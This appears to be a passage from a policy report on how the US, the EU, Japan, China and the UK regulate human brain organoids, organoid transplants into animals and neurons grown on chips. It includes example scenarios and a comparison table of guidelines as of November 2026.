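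In the US, protection for animals that receive human grafts depends partly on who funds the research. The Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, which are the usual hosts. Their main federal protection is a Public Health Service policy that binds institutions receiving its funding. Many private laboratories follow similar standards voluntarily, but a privately funded company that works only with these rats may not be federally required to have an animal committee review its experiments.

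### The EU, Japan and China

The European Union has no law specific to organoids. Under a 2010 directive, projects on live vertebrates and cephalopods need authorisation from the member state, so the directive covers a rat with a grafted organoid but not an organoid in a dish. A newer EU regulation on human tissue, which will apply from August 2027, concerns material intended for use in patients. National law adds some limits. German researchers need approval for each project that uses embryonic stem cells and may only use lines created before May 2007, but these rules don't cover organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells. Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, considers the regulation of organoids in a dish adequate for now but recommends specialised ethics review when researchers transplant them into animal brains.

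Japan's strictest rules also concern embryos. Its human cloning law and the guidelines under it control the mixing of human cells with animal embryos, and since 2019 researchers have been able to seek approval to bring such embryos to term. Those rules don't cover an organoid placed in a newborn rat. Japanese institutions mostly review their own animal experiments under ministry guidelines, without a national licence for each project. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), a consensus paper by scholars from the region, recommends how to regulate the field, but it isn't binding. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs is a co-author, so industry has at least joined the discussion.

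China has gone furthest in writing guidance for organoids. Its science ministry issued an ethical guideline in 2025 that sets stricter standards for brain organoids than for most others, as Wang and Liu (2025), in *Ethical Guideline for Organoid Research*, report. The Nuffield working group, which relied on an English commentary, believes it was the first ethics guideline anywhere devoted to organoids. It calls for:

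- research ethics committees with relevant expertise
- consent that donors can renew when research takes an unexpected direction
- limits on mixing human and animal cells in transplants
- several methods of watching for emerging consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity cross-checked against other biological markers.

According to the commentary, the guideline contains no numbers. A laboratory can't tell from it how large a share of an animal's brain cells may be human, or which electrical signal should cause concern. The calibration problem also affects the monitoring requirement.

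In February 2024, China's science ministry published a guideline on human-animal chimeras, animals that contain human cells, for scientists to use as a reference. It asks them to protect the welfare of host animals and to let donors choose which studies use their cells. Separate review measures, in force since December 2023, are binding on Chinese institutions. They require a second review by outside experts for a short list of projects, including those that put human stem cells into an animal embryo or fetus and bring it to term. Grafting human cells into a newborn rat doesn't fit that description.

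### The stem cell society's guidelines

Most stem cell scientists look first to the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body. They have no legal force, but some funders and journals insist on them, and university committees use them to review projects. The 2021 edition sorts research by how much oversight it needs:

1. Category 1 needs no specialised ethics review. Scientists go through the ordinary checks for laboratory work (1A) or also report the project to a committee (1B).
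2. Category 2 needs a specialised committee's approval first. Research on human embryos is a typical example.
3. Category 3 should not go ahead, because it is currently too unsafe (3A) or because it lacks a good reason or is widely considered unethical (3B). Cloning a person is in the last group.

Organoids in a dish belong to the lowest oversight category. According to a report on the Asilomar meeting, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), researchers must report this work, but review is not mandatory, however complex the tissue. The society advises animal committees to add reviewers who understand stem cells when human neural cells are transplanted into the brains of animals after birth. It has no separate category for neurons on chips.

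The guidelines report no evidence of "issues of concern" such as awareness or pain in organoids. They ask researchers to stay alert as the tissue matures for longer or as laboratories join several organoids together, but they don't specify a level of maturity or a number of joined organoids at which anyone should act.

The ISSCR updated its guidelines in 2025 but changed only the provisions on embryo models, which are structures made from stem cells that imitate an early embryo (ISSCR, 2025). According to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*, the update widened review of these models and banned using them for ectogenesis, or development outside the womb. The provisions on organoids therefore date from 2021 and predate the DishBrain paper, the sensory-pathway assembloid and the xenocortical mice.

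### From a single report to a standing process

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also published a study in 2021, *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras*. Its committee thought it extremely unlikely that organoids would become aware or feel pain in the foreseeable future. According to Heidt's *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models*, the committee found existing oversight to be enough. The committee expected that someone would need to reassess this as the tissue became more complex, but it could only advise, and its role ended with the study. The study covered organoids, transplants and chimeras, not neurons connected to computers.

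In November 2025, Pașca, Arlotta and 15 co-authors argued in *Science* that occasional reviews of this kind were no longer enough. They called for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide" the field, with a role for the public and guidance that keeps up with the research. The paper has no legal force, but two of the scientists who have done most to make organoids more complex helped write it.

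Pașca and Greely convened a meeting that month at Asilomar in California, where scientists had agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA in 1975. According to the Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), 70 people took part. Dehaene, Farahany and Kreitmair were among them. The foundation and a Stanford neuroscience institute paid for the meeting, and the full report of the meeting came out in September 2026.

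The participants didn't try to settle whether organoids could become conscious, but they thought it unlikely at present, partly because organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that consciousness in mammals seems to need. That reason holds for a lone cortical organoid but is weaker for assembloids, some of which already join thalamic and cortical tissue. The participants also noted that honeybees, whose brains have fewer neurons than some organoids, are increasingly regarded as possibly sentient.

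Seven working groups tried to design a better system. They mostly agreed on what it should do, including tracking new capabilities, bringing scientists and the public together, writing practical guidance and advising local committees, but they disagreed about who should run it. Most preferred guidance to binding rules, and several wanted journals, funders and professional societies to encourage compliance. The report proposes a two- to three-year process to produce a first draft of guidelines and a system for monitoring the field. Until that draft exists, Asilomar does not change any laboratory's obligations.

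### The UK report and the alliance

The Nuffield working group concluded that Britain shouldn't pass a law now. It found that organoids currently lack the complexity that might indicate sentience, and it thought a statute written around one technology could soon be out of date. It wants the government to prepare ways to regulate new biotechnologies quickly if evidence of a need appears, and to keep the question under review.

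The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that universities and companies log every project that uses neural organoids, and that consent forms mention such uses where they can realistically be foreseen. It also recommends that the Home Office, which licenses animal research, update its 2016 guidance on human material in animals.

The working group also wants guidance to list features that should prompt closer review, without implying that a project should stop. It suggests looking at how complex the tissue is, whether it can interact with an environment through a computer or an animal, whether researchers implant it at a sensitive stage of development, and whether the experiment aims to reproduce pain or enhance an animal's mind.

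The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a preparatory meeting with interested organisations in July 2026 (British Neuroscience Association, *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research*, 2026) and launched a Stakeholder Alliance on 29 October. Its members include the bodies responsible for human tissue, health research and animal licences (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, 2026). They plan to consider organoids combined with animals or computers, and to work towards a shared understanding of what sentience means in this tissue. The alliance has so far announced the likely subjects of its guidance, but no rules.

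### An assembloid on its way into a rat

Suppose a university team grows thalamic and cortical organoids from reprogrammed adult cells and joins them into an assembloid. The team gives the assembloid some of Dehaene and Melloni's pulse tests, then transplants it into a newborn rat.

| Step | Who reviews it in the UK | Who reviews it in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain cells from a new donor | A research ethics committee, with consent rules under tissue law | A review board for research on people |
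| Obtain an existing, anonymous cell line instead | The supplier, under its own conditions | The supplier, under its own conditions |
| Grow and join the organoids | Nobody by law | Nobody by federal law; a stem cell committee, where the university has one |
| Test the assembloid for signs of consciousness | Nobody by law | Nobody by federal law |
| Transplant it into the rat | The university's animal welfare body, then the Home Office | An animal committee, if the university takes Public Health Service money |
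| Watch the rat afterwards | The same bodies, through conditions on pain and distress | The same committee |
| Discard the spare assembloids | Nobody, apart from rules on laboratory waste | Nobody, apart from rules on laboratory waste |

If the assembloid passed all the tests, the team would have no legal duty to tell anyone. A careful team would mention the result when it applied to do the transplant, but the reviewers' job is to weigh the harm to the rat against the benefits of the research. They would count the rat's suffering because rats are protected animals, but not any suffering in the assembloid before the operation.

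In Britain, the reviewers would also have to classify the transplant. In 2011, the Academy of Medical Sciences divided research on animals containing human material into three categories, which the Home Office adopted in 2016. Ordinary work can go ahead with a normal licence. Work that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way needs scrutiny by a national expert body. The third category is work that raises very strong ethical objections or lacks a compelling scientific reason. Nobody has defined "human-like", and the scheme predates organoid transplants in rats. Revah's rats learned to lick in response to a light, which any rat can learn to do, so a transplant like theirs might well count as ordinary. A study designed to give a rat an unusual human ability, such as the geometry test that Farahany and Seth suggest for mice, should probably go to the expert body.

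After the operation, the committee's conditions would cover pain, distress and when the team must kill the rat humanely. Participants at Asilomar saw a weakness in this approach because animal committees judge procedures by what a normal member of the species can feel and do, and a graft might change that. The participants suggested asking beforehand whether a transplant could alter the animal's capacities, and which changes in behaviour should end the experiment.

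The university could close the largest gap without a new law by voluntarily sending the assembloid tests to an ethics committee. But the committee would have little to base its decision on. The Nuffield group heard that people who make decisions about organoid research don't always feel confident doing so.

### Neurons in a box

A company might grow human neurons on chips, sell the chips in a life-support box and rent out access to them online.

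1. The company buys a stem cell line. The supplier can check that the donor agreed to research, but donors often give broad consent, and few older forms would have mentioned computing.
2. Technicians grow the neurons on the chips. They need no licence under UK tissue law, because the neurons formed outside the body, and no animal licence. A private company may not have an ethics committee at all.
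3. The company sells the box. Cortical Labs charges about $35,000 for a CL1, and FinalSpark rents access to its organoids for around $1,000 a month. Ordinary rules on products and biological materials apply, but they protect the people who handle the box and not the cells inside it.
4. A customer runs an experiment. FinalSpark doesn't require users to disclose what they intend to do. Someone could deliver random, high-voltage pulses for a month, or run a test for consciousness, without telling anybody why.
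5. The cells die or the company discards them, and rules on biological waste apply.

Nobody has to review steps 2 to 5 for the sake of the neurons. If the customer works at an American university, its committees for human and animal research would not have to review the work, because it involves neither a human subject nor an animal. The donor, the neurons and the user may also be in three different countries. The Nuffield group wants British tissue banks to refuse foreign requests for uses that would breach UK law or accepted ethical standards. That would help only if the company stated its intentions accurately, and the UK has no specific rules on neuron-on-chip systems that those uses could breach.

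Guidance on organoids might not cover neurons grown on a chip. The definition Nuffield adopted requires cells to organise themselves into something resembling part of an organ. DishBrain's neurons grew in a single flat layer, so they weren't an organoid by that definition. British guidance could still cover such cultures, because Nuffield's report discusses them and the alliance's scope includes related technologies. A rule elsewhere that uses the term "neural organoid" might leave them out.

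The incentives favoured at Asilomar would also have less effect here. Journals can require scientists to show evidence of ethics review before they publish, and funders can withhold grants, but neither has much influence over a company with private investors and customers who never write papers. The report's writer acknowledges that the process still needs to involve more of industry.

Checks may be easiest to add at the supplier. A company that rents neurons over the internet receives every pulse pattern its customers send, so it could limit voltages, ask users for a purpose and refer unusual requests to an independent panel. Logging activity on a device in a customer's own laboratory would be harder. The company would be writing rules for its own paying customers, which is a good reason to have an outsider review the rules.

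### Slow, local and without a trigger

Critics at Asilomar complained that guidelines change too slowly. The ISSCR has made three substantial revisions in 18 years, and the 2021 edition didn't fully address assembloids. But the society can revise one topic without rewriting everything, as it did for embryo models in 2025 after about a year of deliberation, and it could do the same for organoids. Several participants also doubted that stem cell scientists were the right experts to judge sentience, and a faster revision by the same people wouldn't answer that objection.

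The second complaint is that committees review one project at a time. An animal committee in Boston may approve a slightly larger graft than the last one, while another in Tokyo approves a slightly younger host, and neither sees the overall direction of the field. One working group at Asilomar pointed out that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is under way. National registers would help, and Nuffield's recommendation to log projects is a first step. Some participants warned that scientists would resist a system that was too bureaucratic, so a register that required only a paragraph per project would be more likely to succeed than one that required raw data.

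Local review also has advantages, since the people on an animal committee can visit the animals and talk to the staff, which an international body can't. The Asilomar groups mostly wanted to support these committees with training and advice on difficult cases rather than replace them.

The third complaint, that nothing triggers a reassessment, is the most serious for tests of consciousness. Under the ISSCR guidelines, an organoid stays in the lowest category however large or responsive it becomes. Participants at Asilomar suggested comparing organoids with animals whose capacities scientists know, and tracking signs such as sustained oscillations. Oscillations would cause too many false alarms, as they would at Jeziorski and colleagues' checkpoints. Without calibrated tests, those who oppose a trigger can fairly say that any threshold would be arbitrary.

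This objection is stronger against a ban than against a review. A ban based on an arbitrary threshold could block useful medicine for no reason, while a review triggered by a false alarm might only take a team an afternoon with a committee. Triggers can also rely on facts about the design instead of measurements of consciousness, as most of Nuffield's suggested features do. A committee can check whether an assembloid contains midbrain tissue, or whether its output changes its input, without settling which theory of consciousness is right.

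Several international bodies wrote about editing the genes of human embryos after 2015, but participants at Asilomar noted that few, if any, still follow the subject continuously. Organoid research will probably go on for decades, so a committee that meets once and disbands would repeat the problem. A permanent body needs permanent funding, and the source matters because companies and laboratories have an interest in light rules, while governments may avoid controversial topics.

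The table lists what each set of rules or proposals contains as of November 2026.

| Document or law | Issuer and force | Organoids in a dish | Transplants | Neurons on chips | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR guidelines, 2021 and 2025 | Professional society; voluntary, but some funders and journals require them | Lowest review category | Animal committee with added stem cell expertise | No separate category | No evidence of it so far; researchers should stay alert |
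| National Academies report, 2021 | US advisory body; not binding | Existing oversight is enough for now | Existing oversight is enough for now | Outside its subject | Extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future; reassess later |
| *Science* paper, 2025 | Pașca and 16 co-authors; not binding | Standing international monitoring and guidance | Same | No specific rule | Watch for it continuously |
| Asilomar Conference report, 2026 | Meeting of 70 people; not binding | Proposes triggers for review | Ask whether the graft could change the animal's capacities | Consider whether donors should consent specifically | Unlikely now; monitor |
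| Nuffield Council on Bioethics report, 2026 | UK ethics body; not binding | Log projects; no statute yet | Update Home Office guidance | Guidance should cover private companies | Agree on features that prompt closer review |
| UK Stakeholder Alliance, 2026 | Regulators, funders and others; guidance not yet written | Planned | Planned | Within its scope | Plans a shared understanding of sentience |
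| UK law | Parliament; binding | Covers the donor's original cells, not the organoid | Licences and harm-benefit review | Covers the donor's original cells, not the neurons | No test for tissue |
| US law and funding rules | Congress and federal agencies; binding, but partly tied to funding | Mainly cover how researchers obtain cells | Animal committee where Public Health Service money is involved | Mainly cover how researchers obtain cells | No test for tissue |
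| EU law | EU and member states; binding | No specific rule; some national limits on embryonic cells | Authorisation of animal projects | No specific rule | No test for tissue |
| Japanese rules | Parliament and ministries; the cloning law binds | No specific rule | Strict for embryos; institutional review for born animals | No specific rule | No test for tissue |
| Chinese organoid guideline, 2025 | Science ministry; guidance | Expert ethics committees and renewed consent | Limits on mixing cells, without numbers | No specific rule in the published summaries | Monitor with several methods, without thresholds |
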